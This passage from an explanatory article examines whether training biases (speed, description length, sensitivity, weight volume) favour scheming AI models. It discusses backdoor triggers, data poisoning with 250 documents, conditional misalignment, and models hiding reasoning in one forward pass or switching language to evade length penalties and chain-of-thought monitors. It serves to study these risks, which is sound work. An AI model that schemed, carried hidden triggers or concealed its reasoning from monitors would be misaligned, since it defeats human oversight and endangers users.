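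One objection to that argument is that searching takes computation, so the smallest circuit might have the results of the search built in. Hubinger replies that this works for a few tasks but not for many, because built-in answers take up more space with each added task while a learning procedure stays the same size. Carauleanu suggests that the argument could also fail if developers penalize computation during training, because the penalty might push the inner search, as well as the model that contains it, towards fast programs.

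If Hubinger's assumptions hold, a schemer still needs extra computation to reason about training, but this doesn't affect which program the circuit chooses. The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, while the search inside it selects programs that are quick to find, which needn't be quick to run. A preference for speed in training can therefore lead to a preference for simplicity inside the model. This result undermines the idea that penalizing computation guarantees safety. It doesn't show how often the problem would occur, and Hubinger leaves open whether speed penalties could be part of a solution.

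### Networks with a fixed running time

The AI researcher Nora Belrose rejects this whole line of argument. She points out that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance. It doesn't search over programs or circuits of different sizes, so she concludes that preferences for speed or small circuits are irrelevant to it. A comment on *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes the related point that networks with the same number of layers all run at about the same speed.

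The literal version of the speed argument faces a good objection. A standard network performs the same operations on every input whatever its weights are, so a schemer and an aligned model with the same architecture take equally long to run, and gradient descent can't select between them on speed.

But a fixed running time also limits how much computation a model can do. If a schemer uses some of its layers to think about training, it can't use them for the task. Carlsmith's 0.1% is a share of this limited computation, so the objection doesn't refute his estimate. How much the estimate matters depends on how much of the computation the task needs. If a 120-layer network can do its task perfectly well with 60 layers, a schemer can use some of the others to think about training without doing worse at the task.

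Others object that slowness can only disadvantage a model by lowering its reward, in which case speed isn't an inductive bias. Carlsmith allows for the possibility that speed matters through reward, as he does with simplicity, and also for the possibility that training favors speed for its own sake. For example, gradient descent might learn short chains of computation more easily than long ones. In an ordinary network, though, the effect on reward is easier to explain, and it disappears when the model has computation to spare.

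### Reasoning models and length penalties

Both objections apply differently to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One pass through the network still has a fixed running time, but each extra token (a word or part of a word) takes another pass, so the running time of a whole answer varies, and training can change it. For *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI ran its models at several levels of reasoning effort, which produced chains of thought of different lengths.

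Developers have a reason to shorten it, because long answers are slow and expensive. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common method, in which the reward for an answer that is l tokens long is

reward = 1 − γl if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where γ is a small number. If γ is 0.00001, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.96. With another 100 tokens of reasoning about whether to defect, it earns 0.959. This is an average-case speed penalty of the kind Colognese wanted, since every token counts on every problem the model gets right. It also works entirely through reward, as the second objection requires, and developers can set its strength by choosing γ.

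Developers can't set the length penalty very high. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that adding one often makes models perform worse. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that, on a small reasoning model, a penalty on the length of the whole answer cut reasoning by more than 56% on average, while a fixed penalty for every step badly hurt results on hard mathematics problems. Some methods therefore vary the penalty from problem to problem. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two that set a length budget according to the problem's difficulty, and another that compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far for the same problem. These methods should leave a schemer less room for idle reasoning on easy problems.

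Even so, models trained with length penalties can still reason at much greater length than they need to. In the *Stepwise Penalization* experiments, a model trained with a penalty spread evenly over its steps wrote 4,676 tokens on average. The paper's proposed method reached the same accuracy with 3,486, so the first model wrote about a third more than it needed to. By comparison, 0.1% of its reasoning would be about five tokens, which supports Carlsmith's suspicion that costs of this size are too small to stand out from the noise.

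Length penalties also apply only to what a model writes, and models can learn to get around them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* mentions an experiment in which models got around a penalty on word count by reasoning in Chinese. A schemer could similarly avoid a length penalty by doing its extra reasoning within a single forward pass. Shorter reasoning may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that a model monitoring another model's chain of thought tends to detect misbehavior better when the chain is longer. The evidence on length penalties themselves is mixed. The word-count experiment found no consistent effect on monitoring, but another study found that penalties made monitoring worse in toy tasks.

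How much a schemer could think without writing anything down depends on the depth of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems, so a model should struggle to do much planning in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues, who count steps slightly differently, found that this depth has grown slowly, with no open-source reasoning model above 17,000 steps. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. These figures aren't far from the 10,000 steps that Carlsmith assumed.

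Other designs could change this by letting a model feed its internal states back into itself instead of writing text. DiffusionGemma, for example, is a Google model that produces text by revising it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper limit on its hidden depth at 608,016 steps if people can't interpret the states it passes between revisions, and at 23,571 if they can. The limit for the corresponding ordinary model is 21,235. In a model with 600,000 hidden steps, the ten steps in Carlsmith's estimate would be less than 0.002% of the depth, and a length penalty wouldn't apply to any of them.

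## Measures that combine length and running time

Description length favors the schemer and speed favors the aligned model, so a measure that counts both must specify how many bits of program length are equivalent to one extra step of computation. The best-known measures weight the two very differently.

### Levin complexity and the speed prior

The Levin complexity of an output x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that produce x

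Because of the logarithm, doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its score, whether the time goes from 10 steps to 20 or from a billion to two billion.

Levin complexity grew out of the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work in the 1970s on universal search, a method for finding a program that solves a given problem. The search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length l 2^−l of the time. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps, the search finishes running it after about a billion steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, which is 20 for the length plus 10 for the time. Levin complexity is therefore the logarithm of the time the search takes to get a result.

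In 2002 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this kind of search into a prior, a set of probabilities to start from before seeing any data. His speed prior was a computable alternative to the universal prior, which weights programs by length alone and which no computer can calculate exactly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that the speed prior gives each program a weight of roughly

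2^(−2 × length) / running time

The speed prior's penalty on a program, in bits, is twice the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Despite its name, the speed prior therefore gives speed less weight relative to length than Levin complexity does. Filan and colleagues also propose a variant that counts length only once, which is equivalent to applying the halving rule to Levin complexity.

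AI safety researchers often use "speed prior" for any preference for programs that need less computation. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger points out that the running time of step-by-step programs can't define a probability distribution by itself. Anyone who uses running time has to add something like a preference for short programs and decide how much weight to give that preference. Circuit size doesn't require this decision, because the number of operations in a circuit is also a kind of description length. Hubinger saw no clear reason why the weighting built into circuit size would be right for preventing deception, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

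### The same schemer at three exchange rates

Suppose that a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer bits than the aligned model's, which is about the most that Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, thinks a model could save by pointing to a simpler goal. Suppose also that both models need 10,000 steps for their task, and that the schemer needs 10 more to reason about training.

| Measure | Cost of the 10 extra steps | Which model has the lower total cost |
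|---|---|---|
| Levin complexity | log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits | The schemer, by almost 50 bits |
| Linear penalty of λ bits per step | 10λ bits | The schemer if λ is below 5, the aligned model if λ is above 5 |
| Hard cap on steps | Nothing if 10,010 steps fit under the cap | The schemer by 50 bits, unless the cap rules it out |

Under the halving rule, Levin complexity makes the schemer about a million billion times as likely as the aligned model. If scheming doubled the running time, the schemer would lose only one bit of its 50-bit advantage. It would lose the whole advantage only if it ran a million billion times as long as the aligned model. Schmidhuber's speed prior favors the schemer even more because it counts the 50-bit difference in length twice.

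With a linear penalty, the result depends entirely on λ, which the definition leaves unspecified. A λ high enough to rule out this schemer also pushes training towards the lookup tables that a strong preference for speed tends to produce. At 5 bits per step, for example, storing 4,000 extra bits of memorized answers to save 1,000 steps lowers a program's total complexity by 1,000 bits.

Carlsmith's comparison of speed with simplicity implies a much higher rate still, because it treats a given percentage of computation as equal to the same percentage of parameters. In a network with a trillion parameters, one extra step in every 10,000 then counts as much as 100 million parameters, or 100 million bits if each parameter holds one bit. Levin complexity adds about 0.00014 bits for the same step. The two rates differ by a factor of about 700 billion, which explains how one approach can strongly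 favor the schemer while the other strongly disfavors it.

A hard cap is closer to the fixed running time of an ordinary network. If the cap is 12,000 steps, both models fit and only their lengths matter. If it is 10,005, the schemer doesn't fit as it stands, but a modified version might. It could use five fewer steps on its task and get slightly worse results, or it could store the conclusion "do well in training", which would use up some of its 50-bit advantage in length. How much the cap matters then depends on how much reward the schemer loses by using fewer steps and how many bits the stored conclusion takes.

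The claim that training favors a mix of speed and simplicity predicts nothing about schemers until someone states the exchange rate between running time and length. The anonymous comparison of three programs could go no further without that rate. Nobody has measured it for gradient descent, and there may not be a single rate. Hubinger suggests that the human brain, which has plenty of memory but runs slowly, favors stored information over long chains of computation. A different machine could have the opposite bias. Developers of reasoning models choose how much each extra token reduces reward, but not how much each extra bit in the goal's description does, so one side of the exchange rate is unknown even there.

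### Short programs that contain agents

The universal prior ignores running time altogether, which may also leave it open to manipulation. It makes predictions by discarding the programs that don't match the data so far and combining the forecasts of the rest, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. In 2016 Christiano argued that agents living inside some of these programs could take control of the predictions, which would make the prior "malign".

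Mark Xu works through the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the person's typing. The second program would take vastly more computation but possibly fewer bits, because the universe's starting state may have been simpler than a room on present-day Earth. A program could also simulate an even simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

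If a short program runs a simple universe for long enough, intelligent life may evolve there and spread. The inhabitants could then discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe carries weight in other civilizations' universal priors. They work out which parts of their universe a program would most likely output as its prediction, and they arrange for accurate predictions to appear there. Programs that predict badly drop out, so the program that runs their universe gains influence. Then, when someone in our world relies on the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants change the prediction to suit themselves.

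Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with agents and a way of reading data out of it. Xu bases this estimate on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. By contrast, Xu expects the observations leading up to an important decision to contain at least a million bytes of information. Any program that matches them has to be about that long, so the agents' universe would take up very little of it.

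These agents behave like schemers, since they predict well as a means to something else. One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program doesn't contain the change of behavior, because the agents decide on it while the program is running. Hubinger made the same reply when someone asked whether scheming needs extra code. The universal prior is the extreme case of his argument, because it sets no limit on how much a program can work out as it runs.

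Others doubt that the agents could succeed. In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one critic argues that the inhabitants of a simulated world have no evidence about which of its features the program reads out, so they can only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano answers that they can try many places at once and only need to do better than an honest program, which also needs many bits to pick out the data from one particular camera on Earth.

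In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before, for a related reason. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts, so an honest program needs bits to locate the predictor's sensors. Agents who simulate only important decision makers narrow down that location without extra bits. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the agents' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and the agents would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes.

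### How time penalties affect the argument

As an invented example, suppose the agents' program takes 10^60 steps and the honest program takes 10^20. The longer running time adds 133 bits to the agents' program's Levin complexity relative to the honest program's, so the agents' program still has the lower Levin complexity if it is more than 133 bits shorter. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, length counts double, so being 67 bits shorter is enough. Both differences are tiny for programs that are millions of bits long. Xu thinks that a speed prior might let faster programs dominate, but that a universe whose agents develop very quickly could still come out ahead.

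Filan and colleagues prove a bound that seems to offer stronger protection, but it doesn't stop slow programs from dominating the predictions for a particular million-byte record. Under their variant of the speed prior, all the strings that no program can produce within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. If t is 10^60, that limit is 10^-60, but any particular million-byte record could easily have a far smaller probability.

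A linear penalty has a much larger effect. Even at a billionth of a bit per step, 10^60 steps add 10^51 bits, which no saving in length could offset. The same penalty also rules out accurate simulations of our own physics. Hubinger notes that the laws of quantum mechanics are short to write down but notoriously slow to simulate.

A hard cap excludes the agents' universe, and a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that it usually excludes our own universe too. The remaining programs are approximations that can still predict well. Another commenter describes a version of the universal prior restricted to programs below a certain length and running time. Like the averaging predictor Sterkenburg describes, it is guaranteed to have a total error that exceeds that of any predictor within those limits by at most the length of that predictor's program. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors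 happen. If one of the remaining programs is itself a learner with goals, it could predict accurately for years and save its errors for a decision it cares about. Hubinger raised the same worry about fast programs that search for other programs in his argument about minimal circuits.

Some researchers think the problem doesn't depend on simulating universes. In a review under Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that a powerful AI could reason about which simple universes would want to simulate it, without simulating any of them. If it concluded it was probably in such a simulation, it might start doing what the simulators wanted. Kosoy thinks this could happen to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, including neural networks and systems with a speed prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special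 case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi likewise believes a more general argument can replace the part about the universal prior.

Christiano's original argument is about which programs are favored when computation is unlimited, while Kosoy's claim is about what a very capable system might come to believe, whatever training favors. A neural network's computation is limited, and no network with 10,000 serial steps, or even 600,000, can simulate a universe until life evolves. Carlsmith's estimates start from the parameters and steps of a finite network, and at that scale the universal prior is a poor guide to what gradient descent will find.

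### What a limited observer can learn

Recent work on information theory starts from limited computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set a limit on running time and consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within that limit. They choose the program that minimizes

length of the program + expected number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help

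Epiplexity is defined using a hard cap on running time. Among the programs that run within the cap, the one selected has the smallest sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with that much computation can learn. The expected number of encoding bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to the observer.

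Epiplexity can differ greatly from Levin complexity. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random, turns 100 bits into a million. The string has low Levin complexity, because a short, fast program can produce it from the seed. But an observer who doesn't know the seed can't predict the string in a reasonable time. To that observer, it has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no structure to learn.

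The difference also appears in experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. There are 256 rules of the simplest kind, so any of them can be specified in eight bits. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. With rule 30 they made no progress, and with rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure. The length of a rule's description doesn't predict these differences, because it is the same for all three rules.

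Another experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows, as a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought. With little computation, the direct model did better. It seems to have learned a long list of patterns and how they collide, because it didn't have enough computation to apply the rule repeatedly. Above a certain amount of computation, the model that wrote out its steps suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the short rule itself. The estimated length of the best program also fell sharply.

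Finzi and colleagues study data, but their results suggest how a limit on computation might affect comparisons between goals. Some goals are short to state but take a lot of computation to act on. A schemer whose goal is to make paperclips has to derive its good behavior from that goal, and a model whose goal is to do whatever its developers want has to work out what that is. If there isn't enough computation for these derivations, the model has to store their results, which makes its program longer. Both models then lose some of their advantage over a model that stores the intended behavior directly, or over a proxy model with a habit that takes little computation, such as moving right. This loss doesn't show up in a comparison of the goals' shortest statements.

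More computation could reverse the effect. If a model can write thousands of tokens before it acts, it may have enough computation to derive its behavior from a short goal, and the schemer may regain its advantage in length. The rule 54 experiment suggests that this change could be abrupt. But Finzi and colleagues consider that result unusual and expect that, with natural data, extra computation will normally lead models to learn more structure rather than less.

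Researchers can estimate epiplexity from a training run, which is harder to do for description length. A rough estimate is the area between a model's error curve during training and its final error. A more rigorous method trains a second model on the first one's outputs and adds up how much the two disagree during training. These estimates measure how much a model learned from its data, but they wouldn't show whether the model was aligned or a schemer.

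How much work it takes to derive something also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of a risk model that learns about crises from a simulator. The model can learn a lot from the simulated data, but if it also receives the simulator's code, there may be almost nothing left to learn. Similarly, a language model has much less to work out for itself about scheming if its training text explains how developers train AI systems and why a schemer would play along. The same text may also describe what developers want, which would make the aligned model's goal easier to act on too.

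## Sensitivity and frequency: why rare exceptions look almost free

Sensitivity is a property of the function a program computes, which is the full table of inputs and outputs, while description length and running time are properties of the program itself. A function is simple in this sense if small changes to its input rarely change its output. How the program arrives at an output doesn't matter, so a trigger program and a schemer that misbehave on the same inputs are equally simple. If those inputs are rare, both are almost as simple as the aligned model.

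### Average and worst-case sensitivity

For a function that reads n bits and outputs yes or no, the sensitivity at a particular input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs, and worst-case sensitivity is the maximum.

The extreme case is parity, the function that outputs yes if an even number of bits are on. As *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) explains, flipping any bit changes the parity, so the sensitivity is n at every n-bit input. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every input.

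Average sensitivity can be far below the worst case. A majority vote of 1,000 bits outputs yes if more than 500 are on, so flipping one bit can change the output only when exactly 500 or 501 are on. The sensitivity at those inputs is about 500, but they make up only 5% of all inputs, so the average sensitivity is about 25.

### Degree and frequency

Mathematicians also measure the complexity of such functions by breaking them into parities. If +1 stands for a bit that is on and −1 for a bit that is off, the parity of a set of bits is their product, up to a sign. Every function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of these products, each multiplied by a coefficient. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product it contains. When the outputs are also written as +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so each square is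 the share of the function's weight on that product.

For example, take a function that outputs −1 if three bits are all on and +1 otherwise. Its expansion is

¾ − ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)

The rule has degree 3, but 9/16 of its weight is on the constant, 3/16 is on each of degrees 1 and 2, and only 1/16 is on degree 3. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) contrasts a three-bit rule like this one with the parity of three bits, which has all its weight on degree 3.

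The average sensitivity, 0.75 here, is the sum of each degree multiplied by its weight. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) therefore describes it as a measure of the expansion's "average degree". Degree is also a kind of frequency, because a product of many bits changes sign when any one of them flips, much as a high-frequency wave changes sign over short distances. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares a preference for low sensitivity to the preference for low frequencies that researchers have found in other kinds of network.

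### A rule with one rare exception

Suppose that a model receives 1,000 random bits and misbehaves only if 20 particular bits are all on. That happens on one input in 2^20, or about one in a million. At those inputs, flipping any of the 20 bits would stop the misbehavior, so the sensitivity is 20. Inputs with exactly 19 of the 20 bits on are 20 times as common. Flipping the missing bit would start the misbehavior, so the sensitivity there is 1. It is zero everywhere else, so the average is

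20 × 1/2^20 + 1 × 20/2^20 = 20/2^19, or about 0.00004

| Rule | Average sensitivity | Worst-case sensitivity | Degree | Bits needed to name the inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misbehave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misbehave if one particular bit is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Misbehave if 20 particular bits are all on | 0.00004 | 20 | 20 | 138 |
| Misbehave if an even number of those 20 bits are on | 20 | 20 | 20 | 138 |

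How much complexity the exception adds depends heavily on the measure. It adds almost nothing to average sensitivity, by which a model that reacts to one particular bit is about 26,000 times as sensitive. By worst-case sensitivity and degree, the exception is as complex as the parity of the same 20 bits, which is the maximum for any rule on 20 bits. Degree does not reflect how little of the function is complex, since more than 99.999% of the function's weight is on the constant term and less than four trillionths is on degree 20.

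The penalty under description length falls in between. There are about 2^138 ways to choose 20 bits out of 1,000, so specifying which 20 takes about 138 bits, or about 17 characters of text. That is tiny compared with the size of a large network, but under the halving rule it makes this exception about 10^41 times less likely than no exception. A signal with a short description, such as a particular year, would take fewer bits.

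The exception still changes average sensitivity very little when the model's ordinary behavior is complicated. If that behavior is a yes-or-no rule that ignores the 20 bits, and the exception reverses its output, average sensitivity rises by exactly 20/2^19. If the rule uses some of those bits, average sensitivity could rise or fall, but by no more than that.

### What transformers favor

Average sensitivity matters only if training favors functions that score low on it. Most of the evidence that it does comes from transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

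Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, gave many networks random weights and measured the sensitivity of the functions they computed. If every function were equally common, flipping one input bit would change the output about half the time. The random transformers mostly computed functions with much lower sensitivity than that, and with lower sensitivity than those of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs' once the networks fitted every label. The researchers didn't find the same result on two sets of real text, where the networks had to tell positive opinions from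 negative ones.

Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation. A transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long input only if its weights are very precisely set. A tiny random change to the weights usually turns it into a different and much less sensitive function, so gradient descent has trouble finding the right spot. For very long inputs, they proved that the average squared change in a yes-or-no output is at least about

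average sensitivity / n

This lower limit is 1 for the parity of all n bits, which is a large change, but only about 0.00000004 for the exception at n = 1,000, which is practically no constraint.

Their experiments fit the theory. When they trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs grew. The solutions for majority and for copying the first bit were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with input length. Transformers trained on part of a random 10-bit function filled in the missing outputs in a way that made the whole function less sensitive than the true one.

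The theory is coarse, though. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) interprets the theory as predicting that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. A rule that uses a fixed set of 20 bits doesn't meet that condition, so the theory doesn't predict that either the exception or the parity of the same 20 bits is hard. In practice, Bhattamishra and colleagues couldn't get transformers to generalize well on rules that used just five bits out of 100.

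Writing out intermediate steps also weakens the constraint. A model can compute parity by updating a running answer one bit at a time, so each step depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions stayed robust even for inputs of around 300 bits. A reasoning model that writes a chain of thought could therefore compute rules much more sensitive than those a transformer learns to compute in one pass.

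### A proof about random transformers

A proof from June 2026 looks beyond the average. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, counted the inputs at which no single flip changes the output. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such inputs once the inputs are long enough. If the network has L layers and a width of D, the number is at least

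n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the exponent is about 59. This is a bias in transformers, since a function chosen at random from all possible functions has only about a 63% chance of having at least one such input.

Parity has no insensitive inputs, because flipping any bit changes its output. Copying the first bit has none either, despite its low average sensitivity. A transformer with random weights therefore almost never computes either function for all long inputs. The exception has sensitivity zero on all but 21 of every 2^20 inputs, so the same argument doesn't rule it out. This doesn't show that a transformer can learn it, because Kövér and colleagues don't know whether having many insensitive inputs makes a function learnable.

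The result is proved only for random weights. It would also hold for a training method that drew weights at random until they fitted the data, but gradient descent resembles that method only approximately. The result also holds only above some unknown input length. In the experiments, every transformer trained to copy the first bit of a 100-bit string learned to do so perfectly, although the theorem implies that this must fail for long enough inputs. The general bias towards low sensitivity did persist after training on several tasks.

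The proof also leaves out a small constant that transformers usually include to avoid dividing by zero. With it, a single bit's influence on the output shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length, and for long enough inputs a transformer can't reliably compute any function with a worst-case sensitivity of 1 or more. This excludes the exception, but it also excludes every other rule whose output ever changes, so it doesn't favor an aligned model that has to respond to its input.

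### Tolerating an exception and favoring one

A preference for low average sensitivity barely penalizes a rare exception. But if ordinary behavior doesn't depend on the trigger, the rule without the exception still has slightly lower average sensitivity, and it has a shorter description too. The preference therefore doesn't push training towards adding an exception that is never rewarded.

There are about 2^138 possible 20-bit exceptions and only one rule without any, so if each exception is almost as likely as that rule, training would almost certainly produce some exception. Measuring complexity by description length avoids this conclusion, because the halving rule makes each exception 2^138 times less likely than the rule without one. All the exceptions together are then about as likely as that rule, or less likely once we add the bits needed to describe the misbehavior. A bias based only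 on average sensitivity has no such correction for the number of alternatives.

Experiments with wrong labels suggest that transformers sometimes learn a rule without its exceptions. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on a rule that used 4 bits out of 40, with 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped. The transformers learned the true rule and did not fit the flipped labels, although some began to memorize them after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted all the labels and did no better than chance on new inputs. This is only indirect evidence about triggers, because wrong labels scattered at random are harder to describe than a single trigger.

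The bias can also remove exceptions that are part of the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers trained on noisy inputs, with labels based on the clean versions. For many functions, the rule that best predicts the labels from noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true rule, and the transformers converged on the less sensitive rule.

The 20-bit exception is an extreme example. If noise flips each bit with a 5% chance, then when all 20 bits appear to be on, the chance that they really are is only about 36%. A model therefore makes the fewest errors by predicting that the exception never applies. Noise of this kind in training would push a model towards the rule with no exception.

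A preference for low sensitivity doesn't favor the aligned model over the proxy model, either. If one bit of the input in the coin game gives the coin's side, the proxy model's sensitivity to that bit is 0 and the aligned model's is 1. This difference is 26,000 times as large as the sensitivity the exception adds. If average sensitivity were the only influence on training, a simple proxy goal would be a more likely failure than a hidden trigger.

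### Rare in training, common in use

The exception adds little sensitivity because all 20 bits are rarely on at once, but that depends on how often each bit is on. Hahn and Rofin's theory assumes that every input is equally likely. Sensitivity can also be defined for other distributions, as in *Characterizing short-term stability for Boolean networks over any distribution of transfer functions* (2014), which defines the influence of a bit as the probability that flipping it changes the output on an input drawn from the chosen distribution.

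Suppose each bit is on 90% of the time instead of half the time. Flipping one of the 20 bits then changes the output whenever the other 19 are on, which happens with probability 0.9^19, or about 14%. The average sensitivity is 20 times that, or about 2.7. This is roughly 70,000 times what it was before, even though the rule is the same.

A signal can also be missing from training by chance. If a model trains on a million random inputs, there is about a 39% chance that none of them has all 20 bits on. In that case, the rule with the exception fits the training data exactly as well as the rule without it. If the model learns the rule with the exception and users later send it a billion random inputs, it will misbehave about 950 times.

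Other signals are systematically absent from training but appear constantly afterward. The date is one example, since a model can't train on records of events that happen after its training ends. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) built language models that contain several ways of behaving, each tied to certain conditions, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Training selected the behavior that earned the most reward on the training tasks, but this did not guarantee good behavior when the kinds of tasks or the apparent date changed. The experimenters built in the different behaviors deliberately, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how often they arise naturally.

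A trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 would be rare both in training and in use. A trigger such as "the year is later than any year in training" is never true in training but will soon be true in nearly every conversation. Under a measure of sensitivity based on training inputs, both triggers add about zero complexity, so the measure can't distinguish an exception that will probably never matter from one that will soon be the model's normal behavior.

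### How few examples install an exception

When training data does contain an exception, models learn it from surprisingly few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

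The number of special examples needed stayed about the same, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. When Souly and colleagues trained existing models further, increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on how many special ones were needed. The exceptions were also narrow. The models behaved normally without the phrase, and usually did so with similar phrases in the experiments that tested them.

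This result is roughly what we would expect if an exception added a fixed number of bits to a model's description. The exception would be worth including once it improved predictions by more than that many bits, however much other data there was. But the result could also have a more mechanical cause, such as a minimum number of training steps, so it isn't strong evidence that gradient descent minimizes description length.

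In one experiment, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the exception. This could reflect a mild preference for the rule without the exception, or the ordinary updates might have disturbed the weights the exception relied on. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether exceptions learned early in training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behavior needs more examples.

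The behaviors in these experiments probably added little complexity. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that switch from English to French or German when a certain phrase appears. The switch works up to 99% of the time and relies on the parts of the model that already handle those languages. The exception therefore only has to detect the phrase and connect it to an existing ability, much like the check in the "fast deceptive" program. An exception that needed a new long-term goal could add far more complexity. The paper also mentions that early tests found no reliable effect in another family of models, whose training data included 50 conversations of this kind, repeated twice.

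These experiments show that a small amount of data can overcome whatever bias training has against rare exceptions. In each case somebody added the examples to the training data, so the results don't show that exceptions appear without them.

### Exceptions that nobody planted

Some recent results are closer to exceptions that arise by accident. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) further trained four language models on examples of good behavior in a particular area, such as privacy. The examples contained no bad behavior for the models to copy, but misalignment still rose in that area, though mostly not in others. The main exception was a small Llama model whose misalignment on privacy questions reached 13% after training on safety examples, compared with 31.2% after training on privacy examples.

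*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned from a narrow set of misaligned examples and generalized from them differently depending on context. One was later trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. It then gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it was still misaligned when its instructions mentioned coding, and its misbehavior was not limited to code.

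None of the simplicity measures in the table clearly predicts this outcome. A model that behaves well everywhere would be simpler than one that behaves well except when coding comes up, and would fit the 10,000 good examples just as well. Path dependence is a likely explanation. The model was already misaligned, and the good examples changed its behavior mainly in similar situations. Once training has created an exception, a preference for simpler functions may be too weak to remove it.

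Coding is also one of the most common uses of language models, so this exception was rare only in the tests. *Conditional misalignment* warns that someone who hasn't seen the misaligned training data probably wouldn't guess which cue to test, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical.

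## Weight-based measures: counting, volume and norm

Average sensitivity barely distinguishes a model with a rare exception from one without, and it doesn't account for how many different exceptions are possible. Measures based on a network's weights distinguish the two models and also reflect the number of possible exceptions. They rate a function by how many settings of the weights compute it, by how few weights it needs, or by how small those weights can be.

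### Parameter volume

Training starts from random weights. The parameter volume of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that weights drawn in this way compute f. Taking a logarithm turns it into a complexity in bits:

complexity of f = −log₂ P(f)

If one random draw in 1,024 computes f, its complexity is 10 bits.

Suppose a tiny network computes w₁ × w₂ × x, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Five of the nine possible settings always output zero, and two copy the input. "Always output zero" therefore has a complexity of 0.85 bits, and "copy the input" has 2.17 bits. More settings produce zero because once either weight is 0, the other can take any value.

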